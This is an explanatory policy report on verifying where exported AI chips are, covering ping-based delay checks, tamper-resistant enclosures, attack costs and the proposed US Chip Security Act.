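Brass and Aarne favour a method that relies on the speed of light. A landmark server, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock. The chip signs the nonce and replies, and the server stops the clock and checks the signature. If the round trip takes time T, the chip needs at least time p to process the request, and signals travel no faster than v, then the distance d to the chip satisfies

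d ≤ v × (T − p) / 2.

The travel time is divided by two because the signal covers the distance twice. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, including 1 millisecond of processing, the signal travels for 4.5 milliseconds each way. Light in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km per second, so the chip is at most 900 km away. A radio or laser link could carry the signal at close to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, so a checker who is worried that the owner has such a link should allow 1,350 km.

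The checker should also set p to the shortest time in which anyone could produce the signature. If the checker subtracts 1 millisecond but the owner has found a way to sign in 0.2 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 980 km away at fibre speed instead of 900 km. Subtracting nothing is safest, and raises the limit to 1,000 km.

One landmark puts the chip somewhere inside a circle. A second landmark gives another circle, and the chip must be where the two overlap. If the landmarks are 1,000 km apart and the chip is within 600 km of each, the overlap is a lens 200 km wide and about 660 km long. A third landmark to one side can rule out part of the lens.

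Real measurements give larger circles because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. Brass and Aarne describe data that travelled 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, which are about 7,500 km apart. Congestion adds further delays. A landmark can reduce the effect of congestion by sending perhaps 20 pings (short test messages) and using the fastest reply, since congestion can only slow a signal down.

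An implementation outline with the same title as the IAPS report, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests calibrating the landmarks. They would ping each other to learn how delay relates to distance in their region, then assign each delay a maximum distance that holds in about 95% of cases. The outline cites research that located internet hosts with a median error of under 100 km, including a test in Europe with 80 landmarks. Those experiments didn't use AI chips. Calibration also gives up the physical guarantee, because a chip with an unusually direct connection can appear closer than it is.

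### Why a slow reply proves little

A fast reply proves that the chip is near the landmark, as long as no other chip can produce its signature. A slow reply could come from a distant chip or from a nearby one with a poor connection. According to Brass and Aarne, the average round trip from Seoul takes about 356 milliseconds to Shanghai and about 349 to Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away.

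An example using a landmark in Osaka and real network data illustrates what this means for export controls. A chip in Tokyo has a one-way delay of 4.665 milliseconds, which puts it within 933 km of Osaka and therefore outside China. If the owner resells the chip to a company in Shanghai, the delay rises to 24.24 milliseconds. The chip could then be anywhere within 4,848 km of Osaka, an area that includes both Shanghai and Tokyo. The longer delay doesn't prove that anyone smuggled the chip, but the owner can no longer use the delay to show that it is still in Japan.

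The Tokyo result also depends on the assumed speed. At the speed of light in a vacuum, 4.665 milliseconds allows about 1,400 km, just enough to reach Shanghai. Brass and Aarne applied this stricter limit to real ping times and thought it might fail to clear honest chips in more than half of cases. A landmark in Tokyo would probably solve the problem in this example.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators should assume a chip is in a restricted country when its reply is too slow to rule that out. This removes the benefit of deliberately delaying the signal. It also shifts the burden of proof to owners, so an honest company with a bad connection would have to improve it or show another way that it still has its chips.

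### Sites near a border

The closer a site is to a restricted country, the closer its landmark has to be. Suppose the site is b km from the border, the landmark is s km from the site, and detours make the calculated distance k times the true one. In the worst case, the landmark lies between the site and the border, only b − s km from restricted territory. The circle stays outside that territory if ks is less than b − s, or

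s < b / (k + 1).

Tokyo is about 400 km from Osaka in a straight line, so the 933 km in the example gives a k of about 2.3. With the same k, a data centre in Gdansk, about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, would need a landmark within about 30 km. A site 1,000 km from a restricted country could use one 300 km away.

At very short distances, small uncertainties in processing time start to matter. An unexplained 0.1 milliseconds adds 10 km to the distance estimate at fibre speed. For sites near borders, O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding authenticated satellite signals, though owners would have to install antennas and might need a secure clock near the chip.

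*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) notes that a landmark very close to the chip could reveal the chip's precise location, which some owners may want to keep private. It suggests that a specially designed chip could measure the delay itself and sign only a statement that it is in an allowed area. The checker would then have to trust the chip's own clock.

### Chips that can't answer

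A chip can reply only when it is switched on and connected. Avellar and Grunewald warn that the method therefore reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and that it can't detect diversion on the way to the data centre. This gap is serious because much of the alleged smuggling in the Super Micro case happened before any data centre had installed the servers.

A regulator could narrow the gap by setting a deadline for each chip's first reply, for example 90 days after delivery. In a case like Super Micro's, thousands of chips would have missed the deadline, and the replicas in the warehouse couldn't have replied in their place. Inspectors would then have known which warehouse to visit and which servers to switch on. If a chip stopped replying later, officials could check its status in a registry.

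Some working chips would also fail to respond. Data-centre firewalls normally block outside pings, so owners would have to allow pings from the landmarks. Secure facilities may have no internet connection, which O'Gara and colleagues list as an open problem. Such sites would probably need an inspection or a trusted landmark inside the building.

### The cost, and a prototype

Brass and Aarne think chip designers could add delay checks to existing chips through software. They expect that detecting smuggling would take several dozen landmarks at most, with more of them in East Asia and Eastern Europe than in regions far from restricted countries. They very tentatively estimate that each landmark server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At the top of those ranges, 50 servers would cost $150,000 to set up and $325,000 a year to run. They estimate that the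 whole system would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

More recent estimates are higher. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. That annual range matches an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, reported in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Even $12.5 million would be only $6 to $8 for each H100 that NVIDIA shipped in 2024. Investigating suspicious results could easily cost more than running the servers.

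The method has also worked in a demonstration on NVIDIA's H100. According to Transformer, the demonstration used servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial service, which suggests that a regulator could rent landmarks instead of building them. Avellar and Grunewald describe the prototype as rudimentary. The demonstration is good evidence that an H100 can take part in the exchange, but neither account gives a measured accuracy, so it shows little about how precisely the method can locate one.

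The start-up Lucid Computing describes a plan for a harder test in *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. An independent team would attack a verification system on two servers with eight H100s each. One of the claims tested would be where the computing takes place. The host institute would design the attacks without Lucid reviewing them in advance, and the results would be made public even if they were negative.

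### NVIDIA's fleet software

*Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), a Reuters story in Free Malaysia Today, reported in December that NVIDIA had privately demonstrated an optional location feature. The feature would time communication between a customer's GPUs and NVIDIA's servers, and an NVIDIA official expected it to be about as accurate as other internet-based location services. According to TechInformed, NVIDIA planned to offer it first on Blackwell chips and was looking into options for older ones.

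NVIDIA then announced opt-in software for monitoring fleets of GPUs, and in May 2026 it released Fleet Intelligence, the service described earlier. A small program on each server sends data about the GPUs, the server and its network connections to NVIDIA's cloud, and the owner sees the results on a dashboard. The service can monitor Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The program can't change the server's settings, and outsiders can read its source code to see what it collects.

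As of late 2026, it isn't clear whether customers can use the delay-based timing check in the released service. NVIDIA says owners can group their machines into "compute zones", which include machines enrolled at the same physical or cloud location, but its launch post doesn't describe any test of whether a machine is there. NVIDIA's August 2026 documentation describes the service as a tool for inventory, integrity and health monitoring, and doesn't mention location.

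NVIDIA doesn't describe any reporting to export officials. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* notes that the software may be less useful against smugglers because it is optional.

### Timing without the maker's key

All of these systems depend on a key that the maker put into the chip. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) proposes an alternative for people who rent a GPU and have no access to signed reports. A GPU contains many processing units, and the time each one takes to read from memory depends partly on where it sits on the chip. The paper's program measures these times and uses the resulting map as a fingerprint. It then combines hashes of the map, the program and its settings with network measurements in a "topology certificate", which a checker can verify without a GPU.

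They tested five rented GPUs: a V100, an H200, a B200, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. The RTX 5090's map hardly changed during six hours at full load. The program also distinguished the RTX 5090 from the RTX PRO 6000 with 100% accuracy, but telling two different products apart is much easier than telling apart two chips of the same model. Memory timings also differed between generations. On the B200, which joins two dies in one package, reading memory across the join took about 30 extra clock cycles.

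For location, they compared the claimed site and 11 false ones with the limits set by the speed of light in fibre.

| Test | Measuring points used | Radius of the tightest circle | Result | False sites rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run, at a claimed site in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | Continental scale only | 9 of 11 |
| B200 | 168 | 79 km | Within 44 km of the claimed site | 11 of 11 |
| V100 | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km of the declared site | 11 of 11 |

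In the first run, timing alone couldn't distinguish Sofia from Reykjavik. The B200 result was much better because one measuring point was close enough to get a reply in 0.79 milliseconds. Alpay and Alpay had to discard one further measuring point for the B200 because it reported an impossibly fast reply. Its registered location was probably wrong. All 11 false sites were rejected, but they were scattered around the world, which made them easier to rule out than the move to a neighbouring country that a smuggler is more likely to be hiding.

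Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint protects against relays, because a stand-in at the claimed site couldn't reproduce the right GPU's map. The experiment doesn't fully support this. The measuring points timed replies from an open network port on the server, while a separate program measured the GPU. A server in the right place could therefore answer the timing test and pass the fingerprint program to a GPU somewhere else. Putting both results in one certificate shows that nobody has changed them since, but not that they came from the same building. Tee and Happel try to avoid this problem by timing the fingerprint itself, though their version has the speed and registration difficulties described earlier.

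Alpay and Alpay acknowledge several other limits. The host can cut the power, refuse to run the program or avoid the services that measure its location. It can also add delay, so a slow reply is ambiguous. The certificate does not show whether the firmware is genuine. They recommend the maker's attestation where it is available, so their method is most useful for renters with older or cheaper GPUs.

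### Relays, stolen keys and safeguards

A dishonest owner could leave a server in Kuala Lumpur and have it forward a landmark's requests to a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away. The extra round trip would take at least 25 milliseconds through fibre, or 17 at the speed of light in a vacuum. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur required a reply within 5 milliseconds, the relayed reply would arrive too late.

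*The Chip Security Act* (2026), co-written by GeoComply, which sells location technology, says it is physically impossible to make a chip appear closer than it is. This is true if the checker calculates distance using the speed of light in a vacuum and the chip's key is safe. A calibrated estimate is easier to beat, because a private fibre line can avoid the detours and congestion that the calibration allows for. If someone extracts the key, another device near the landmark can sign the replies while the real chip works elsewhere.

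**Dense landmarks** help against fast private links. When a landmark is close enough for honest chips to reply within 2 milliseconds, a checker can require replies within that time. Even at the speed of light, such a reply must have come from within 300 km. But more landmarks give attackers more targets. Brass and Aarne cite research in which attackers who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated location by about 700 km. Landmarks can ping each other to expose one with a false clock or location, and some methods of calculating location tolerate a minority of faulty landmarks.

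**Declared sites** make checking easier, because confirming that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur is simpler than searching the world for it. They also make cheating harder, because a smuggler needs chips registered close to where they will really be. A chip registered in Canada would have trouble passing the check from South Africa. A checker can also compare chips that share a declared site. If 950 reply in 2 milliseconds and 50 take 30 milliseconds, congestion on the site's internet connection is unlikely to explain the difference.

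Repeated checks reduce false alarms. A regulator that tests 1,000 honest sites every day, each with a 1% chance of failing, would get about 3,650 false alarms a year. Acting only after three failures in a row would cut that to about one every three years if failures were independent. Network faults can last for days, so the real number would be higher, but the implementation outline's advice to look for a consistent pattern over hours or days still seems sensible. A sudden, lasting change in a chip's usual delay is also worth checking, even if the new delay is within the limit.

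Avellar and Grunewald would use delay checks for initial detection and follow up anomalies with video or a visit. They rate the checks' effectiveness as high, the same as for site visits. Brass and Aarne expect the checks to deter companies that are afraid of being caught, but think motivated and sophisticated adversaries could probably get around them. Brass and Aarne's view seems more convincing when a chip's owner has a state's help, at least until there is better evidence that the keys are safe.

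A copied key might not trigger an alarm, because another device holding the key could reply on time every day. Inspectors would therefore need to visit some sites that had passed every check and examine the chips as well as their signatures.

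## How well can chips and their keys withstand an owner who wants to tamper?

To copy a chip's secret key, an owner has to defeat the chip's hardware security. Most hardware security protects an owner from outsiders, such as thieves and hackers. But under export controls, the attacker may be the owner, who can take the chip to a laboratory and work on it for months.

O'Gara and colleagues use three settings to describe how hard an owner might try to tamper with a chip. In a minimally adversarial setting, the owner spends little and badly wants to avoid discovery, as an ordinary cloud company might. In a covertly adversarial setting, the owner will spend a lot but still wants to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial setting, the owner doesn't care who finds out. A seal that reveals tampering could deter a smuggler who expects an inspection, but it would not stop a government that had openly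 abandoned its commitments.

### Degrees of protection

Tamper-resistant hardware makes interference difficult. For example, extracting the secrets from a bank card's chip takes skill and equipment that most thieves don't have. Tamper-evident hardware shows that someone has interfered. A numbered seal on a server's case does this by breaking when the case is opened. Tamper-responding hardware detects interference and acts on it. The IBM 4758, a security module that went on sale in 1998 according to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, could erase its keys if someone tried to break in.

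The US standard FIPS 140-3 sets four security levels for devices that hold cryptographic keys. In simplified form, the physical requirements are:

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | Seals, coatings or locks that show signs of tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, and circuits that erase keys when someone opens a cover |
| 4 | A complete envelope that detects a break-in from any direction and erases keys, plus protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages |

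*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) found only four products that reach the top level, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, although researchers had broken an older IBM device. The makers publish little about how the protections work, so outsiders can't easily judge how well they would withstand an attack by a state.

Even a level 4 certificate doesn't cover everything an export officer needs, because it concerns protecting secrets. Erasing a chip's key keeps the key from an attacker, but a smuggler may accept an accelerator that has lost its key and still computes.

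### What chipmakers promise

NVIDIA's confidential computing feature lets customers run sensitive work on GPUs that someone else owns. It protects data in use even from an administrator with full control of the server (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). The GPU also runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. This comes close to guarding against a hostile owner, but mainly one who attacks through software.

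Tee and Happel, citing the same NVIDIA white paper, note that confidential computing isn't designed to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access. A third-party guide, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*, lists as out of scope opening the chip's package and probing the memory inside. Bellemare says today's commercial secure processors generally exclude physical attacks, which is why some projects that rely on them accept only machines run by a trusted cloud company.

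These exclusions matter in practice, because researchers have already extracted attestation keys from commercial processors.

### Breaking one chip or a whole product line

Suppose an owner extracts the key of accelerator 4471, puts it in a small device in Kuala Lumpur, and ships the accelerator to Shenzhen. The device can answer location checks for 4471 but not for any other accelerator, because each has its own key. Diverting 1,000 accelerators this way would therefore take 1,000 extractions.

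A single stolen key does much more damage if a checker accepts any genuine chip without identifying it, because the owner could then use that key for every reply. A registry that requires each chip to reply under its own ID prevents this.

Other failures expose every chip of a model at once. Someone might find a flaw in their shared start-up code, or steal the key the maker uses to sign firmware. *Technical Options* gives the example of an enclosure that makes an accelerator unusable by destroying its only copy of essential firmware. An attacker who obtained that firmware once, perhaps from a rogue employee, could revive every accelerator protected this way.

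Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, thinks states could take individual chips apart, but that doing this to thousands would be uneconomical. Ansari is more worried about a state planting a weakness during design, manufacture or packaging, because the weakness would affect a whole production run and is hard to find afterwards.

### When an attack stops paying

Published estimates of what an attack costs differ enormously. In a forum comment, jonathan h wrote that modifying one chip at a rented laboratory would probably cost under $1,000, including about a day of preparation. The same user has advertised jobs at TamperSec, a start-up that sells protective enclosures for AI hardware and so benefits if attacks look cheap. *TEE Chip Attacks* puts the cost of an attack at about $1 million, a guess based on the price of equipment and a team of experts, and says it knows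 of no published attack that reported its cost.

The two figures could both be roughly right if developing the method costs $1 million and repeating it costs $1,000. Whether repeating it pays depends on the smuggler's margin and on how many chips the work destroys. If a fraction f of attempts ruins the chip, the average profit per attempt is

(1 − f) × M − f × V − c,

where M is the margin on a smuggled chip before laboratory costs, V is what the smuggler paid for the chip, and c is the laboratory cost. Assume that V is $30,000, close to the average price in the Super Micro case, and that M is $10,000 after shipping and bribes. The attack then pays only if the laboratory cost is below these limits:

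| Share of chips ruined | Highest laboratory cost at which the attack pays |
|---|---|
| 0% | $10,000 |
| 10% | $6,000 |
| 20% | $2,000 |
| 25% | $0 |

If the attack costs $1,000 per chip, it loses money once it ruins more than 22.5% of the chips. With 10% ruined, the smuggler would make $5,000 per attempt on average and recover a $1 million development cost after 200 attempts. A designer can therefore deter smugglers by making tampering more likely to ruin the chip, as well as more expensive.

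These numbers make Ansari's economic argument look too optimistic. At $1,000 each, treating the roughly 80,000 chips in the Super Micro case would cost $80 million, compared with margins of $800 million. Time might be a bigger obstacle than cost. At one day per chip, 20 teams working 250 days a year would need 16 years, though they could probably save time by preparing chips in batches.

The $1,000 estimate may also be too low for leading accelerators. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) points out that the smallest features on such chips are too small for most common editing tools to resolve. Nobody seems to have published a failure rate for this kind of work on an H100.

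The calculation is much less useful for a state. A government that wants computing power for military reasons doesn't need to make a profit, and an extra $1,000 adds only about 3% to the price of a $30,000 chip.

### Revoking keys and updating firmware

A maker can revoke a stolen key's certificate, but only after it learns of the theft, which may take an inspection. NVIDIA's *Product-Specific Terms for NVIDIA Confidential Computing* require customers to promptly tell their own users if NVIDIA revokes any of the feature's output, and to explain how to fix the problem.

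Revocation is also a blunt response to a flaw that affects a whole chip model. If NVIDIA revoked the certificates of every H100, it would cut off honest owners along with smugglers.

Key rotation means replacing a key before or after someone steals it. The layered keys described earlier change with each firmware release, but an attacker who has extracted the root secret they are derived from can calculate the new keys too. The factory usually writes this secret permanently into the chip, so the maker can't replace it.

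An owner might also try to reinstall old firmware with a known flaw. Rollback protection prevents this, typically with a counter in the chip that can only go up. The chip rejects any firmware with a version number below the counter's value. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, an owner who has installed version 1.8.0 of the firmware for its Hopper server platform can't go back to 1.7.1 or earlier.

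None of the measures described so far forces an owner to install the update. *Technical Options* suggests that chips could stop working unless they regularly received a signed digital licence, and that each licence could specify the oldest firmware version allowed. Someone could deliver the licences on a storage device, so the chips wouldn't need an internet connection. If licences lasted three months, an owner could put off an urgent update for up to three months. Shorter licences would reduce that delay but make more work for honest owners.

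O'Gara and colleagues describe how to keep owners from misusing the licences themselves. Each licence would name one chip, so it wouldn't work on another, and carry a higher number than the previous licence, so the chip could reject old ones.

Chips already sold are harder to secure. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. A maker could offer existing owners firmware that requires a licence, but a smuggler would have no reason to install it. A patch also can't repair a flaw in read-only start-up code. Governments would therefore have to rely on inspections of chips already sold, or on new hardware fitted around them.

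### Enclosures that detect a break-in

A tamper-responding enclosure surrounds the chip with a fine mesh of conducting tracks. A circuit constantly measures the mesh's electrical properties, which change if someone drills or cuts through it. Other sensors watch for unusual temperatures, voltages, light or radiation, and a battery keeps them running when the power is off. The designer has to decide whether the chip should be destroyed when the battery runs down, even if the owner had only left it in storage, or remain intact but unprotected.

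The mesh can also act as a physically unclonable function (PUF), so damaging it destroys the chip's key. This version doesn't need a battery, but *Technical Options* warns that checking the mesh this way may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks.

To keep a smuggler from using a chip after a break-in, the enclosure has to disable the chip as well as erase its keys. *Technical Options* discusses applying a damaging voltage, permanently changing thousands of tiny switches in the chip, and burning the chip with a heat-producing material. Designers could add a circuit to apply the voltage to existing products, but the switches have to be part of the original chip design. A talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) described experiments to find the smallest detonator that would reliably destroy a GPU while limiting harm to nearby parts and people.

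False alarms would be expensive with any of these methods. If each of 10,000 enclosures gave a false alarm once a century, the operator would lose 100 accelerators a year, worth about $3 million, or 1% of the value of all the accelerators. Each loss could also interrupt a training run that used thousands of others.

### Cooling and repairs

An accelerator enclosure would be much harder to make tamper-resistant than the IBM and Private Machines devices. A single NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and the enclosure has to let that heat out without leaving an opening for tools. For air cooling, *Technical Options* suggests filling the vents with metal foam, which lets air through but blocks any straight path inside. For liquid cooling, a sealed loop could carry heat to the enclosure wall, where a second loop would take it away. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024)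 points out that fast data cables also have to cross the wall.

The designer also has to choose how much to enclose. A larger enclosure is easier to build because it doesn't have to fit tightly around each chip, but one successful break-in exposes everything inside, and it needs repairs more often. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year mentioned earlier, a sealed box of eight GPUs has about a 4% chance of needing a new GPU within a year. For a rack of 72, the chance is about 28%, not counting failed cables, pumps and power supplies.

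Operators could install spare GPUs in the rack and leave the broken ones inside. This works well when all the GPUs connect through central switches, as in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks. It is harder with Google's chips, which connect to their neighbours in a grid, so one failure disrupts the routes around it.

### A second processor to watch the first

Proposals for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) add a second chip inside the enclosure. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, this "guarantee processor" sits between the accelerator and the outside world. It can read the data and instructions going in and out, encrypt what leaves, and sign statements about what the accelerator has done. It could also enforce rules, for example by stopping the accelerator when its licence runs out.

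Ideally, the guarantee processor's design would be public, so that a buyer or a foreign government could examine it. *Technical Options* describes the network card as the most promising place for outside developers to start, because data already passes through it and operators can replace it without changing the accelerator. But an owner who tampered with the connection between the card and the accelerator could feed the guarantee processor false information, so the enclosure has to protect both.

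*Embedded Off-Switches* proposes spreading the protection across the accelerator instead. Thousands of small security blocks would each control a piece of essential logic and check licences independently, so an attacker would have to defeat many of them. Ansari reports a target of under 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of an H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 is enough once designers add defences against physical attacks, which, judging by bank cards, take up a lot of space. Blocks four times as large would still use only 2% of the chip.

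### Seals and cameras

Tamper evidence is easier to add to existing data centres. Inspectors could seal the servers and point cameras at them, as they do with nuclear material, and examine the seals on later visits. Some Cold War seals turned out to be breakable, but according to *Technical Options*, it would be difficult to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators undetected.

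If an owner has tampered with 5% of the servers, and tampering always leaves visible traces, checking 59 servers at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of the altered ones. If the owner has tampered with only 0.1%, the same check has about a 6% chance. Seals are therefore much better at exposing large-scale smuggling than at protecting a secret that an attacker can steal from a single chip.

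The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that operators could in principle assemble from off-the-shelf parts. The system uses guards, access controls and inspections to ensure the equipment is wired correctly, and does not rely on seals, PUFs or signing keys as its only defence.

### How soon, and how secure?

Most time estimates range from about one to four years, but they cover different things and assume that companies make a serious effort.

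| Source | What it would take | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, January 2024 | Hardening the security of AI chips, by leading chip firms | 18 months to 4 years |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, November 2024 | Designing and testing one version of FlexHEG | Under 2 years |
| *Technical Options*, June 2025 | A tamper-evident enclosure for existing data centres | 1 to 3 years |
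| *Technical Options*, June 2025 | Deploying a full FlexHEG system, if it fits easily into existing equipment | 2 to 4 years |

Ansari cites an estimate that widespread use would take a further four years after development, because new chips replace old ones gradually. *Technical Options* estimates that an outside project to build a working FlexHEG system would cost between $10 million and $100 million, which is small compared with the $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case.

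The shortest of these estimates have already passed without a finished product. In April 2026, Ansari still classed FlexHEG as a plausible idea without a working prototype. At least one group says it has demonstrated prototypes of tamper-proof computing hardware, and TamperSec says its enclosure prevents nanometre-scale changes to AI chips. Neither seems to have published results from an independent attempt to break in, and no leading accelerator appears to ship in a tamper-responding enclosure.

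Experts also disagree about how much security is achievable. CNAS is fairly optimistic because leading chips already have many of the necessary features, and it sees tamper evidence as a feasible next step where inspectors can visit. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic, and expect inspectors, cameras, power measurements and on-chip checks together to be enough to control declared sites. As a last resort, someone could cut the power to the whole building. But they assess only technical feasibility, and an owner who controls the building could refuse to let anyone near the switch.

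The case for doubting tamper resistance is stronger when inspectors can't reach the chip. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* finds only limited evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice. *Technical Options*, although it supports building these systems, says that states can probably defeat today's best enclosures. It cannot estimate the cost per device, which a government would need to know to judge whether a state could defeat the enclosures on ten chips or 100,000.

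## Should governments require chip tracking?

The United States may soon require companies to keep track of exported AI chips, although nobody can yet say what it would cost a state to defeat the protections on them. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to check that nobody has diverted these chips to countries such as China.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (The Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*). Its supporters then worked to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. The bill takes language from the Act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions*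 (2026). The House could vote within days, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). As of 9 December, both chambers still had to pass the bill and the president had to sign it.

### What the bill would require

The bill's sponsor, Republican congressman Bill Huizenga, published a full version in June (Huizenga 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). Negotiators may have changed some details since.

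The June text covers chips and computers in the export-control categories for advanced computing, but only if their makers designed or marketed them for data centres. It exempts CPUs and chips that mainly route network traffic. Gaming cards would generally be exempt too, although some people use them for AI. The requirement applies to exports and to later transfers abroad, so it would cover a Malaysian company that sold a used accelerator to another Malaysian company. It would not apply to chips in the United States or to a foundry that only makes other firms' designs.

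Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for each product. The options are:

- periodic audits or inventories at the chip's approved destination
- periodic company attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from a firm with its headquarters in the United States, one of its subsidiaries, or another firm that Commerce considers reliable
- ping-based location checks, in which a landmark server times the chip's reply
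- any other mechanism, or combination, that Commerce decides can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

Commerce could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies. It could implement the bill without using pings, although most descriptions of the bill focus on location tracking.

If the president signed the bill on 20 December 2026, the deadlines in the June text would fall on these dates:

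| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce recommends mechanisms to Congress | 210 days | 18 July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes rules | 270 days | 16 September 2027 |
| Commerce issues the final rule and requires a mechanism | 1 year | 20 December 2027 |
| Commerce assesses possible improvements, then repeats this yearly for three years | 2 years | 20 December 2028 |
| Commerce requires any improvements from the first assessment | 2 more years | 20 December 2030 |

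The yearly assessments would have to estimate the cost of tampering with chips on a large scale, which is the figure missing from the debate over tamper resistance.

The final rule may, but doesn't have to, require companies to report to BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time to check or repair it. An inconclusive result could therefore trigger a report, even with no evidence of smuggling. Commerce could also keep a record of each chip's location and current end user, much like the chip registry described earlier, and require designers, sellers and others to supply the information.

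Huizenga's bill specifies that it does not direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or a geofence (a control that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area). It also doesn't direct the department to require location checks that need hardware changes. But another clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers, so the bill isn't a general ban on kill switches.

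### How the requirements loosened

Early plans were stricter than the bill introduced in May 2025. Before then, Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who became a cosponsor, wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from booting up. The bill focused on location. S&P Global's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025) says it required chip manufacturers to build location verification into their products. The bill gave Commerce six months to impose this requirement and obliged exporters to report diversion.

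By March 2026, the committee's version allowed a year and treated location checks as one of about four options. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, suspects that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. Under the March text, Commerce had to require reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June text instead made the requirement consistent with Commerce's own recommendations, so Commerce could require very little if it recommended very little.

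Some of this flexibility is sensible. An American cloud company that runs its own data centre in Norway is a much smaller risk than an unknown reseller, and making both use the same system would waste money. But Commerce might accept the weakest option for everyone.

Rehman, who says she has no legal background, also objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits. Owners who know when inspectors are coming can prepare for them, as prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case. But the June text would not stop Commerce from requiring surprise visits and letting inspectors choose their sample on arrival.

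### The case for a requirement

Supporters argue that voluntary checks haven't been enough. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the country needs confidence that exported chips won't end up with the Chinese military. Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told senators in December that he believed people were smuggling computers with NVIDIA chips into China. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang adds that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

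A check can be useful without catching every smuggler. Suppose a smuggler makes $10,000 on a $30,000 chip, and anyone caught pays the maximum fine of twice the chip's value, or $60,000. Smuggling loses money on average once the chance of being caught and fined exceeds one in six. This should deter a server maker or an established distributor, especially since its managers could also go to prison. The fine is a much weaker deterrent for a front company that can close before paying.

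The cost seems low by comparison. Even the highest estimate given earlier for running landmark servers, which excludes follow-up investigations, is 0.5% of the value of the servers in the Super Micro indictment.

Tracking could also allow more exports. Commerce's first report would have to include any recommendations for loosening export rules for chips with a security mechanism. Suppose officials will license a sale only if the chance of diversion is below 5%. If tracking cut that chance from 10% to 3% for a buyer in a middle-risk country, they could approve a sale they would otherwise refuse. This is probably the best argument to offer buyers in places such as Malaysia, because they would get something in return for accepting the checks. But the June text provides only for recommendations, so Commerce could impose the tracking without relaxing the controls.

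Whether governments should require chip tracking also depends on what officials want to prevent. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed exports of NVIDIA's H200 to China case by case rather than presuming it will refuse them, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Once some H200s are legally in China, a ping that locates one near Shanghai can't show whether the licensed buyer or a military laboratory is using it, but an audit might.

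### Can companies do it?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts NVIDIA as a member, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster later told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA representatives had responded in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests to confirm the account.

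Foster is a cosponsor, so his account would be weak evidence on its own, but it fits other evidence. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes NVIDIA as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop", and points to working prototypes on the H100. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites two sources who say that Alphabet, Google's parent company, tracks its own AI chips in a similar way.

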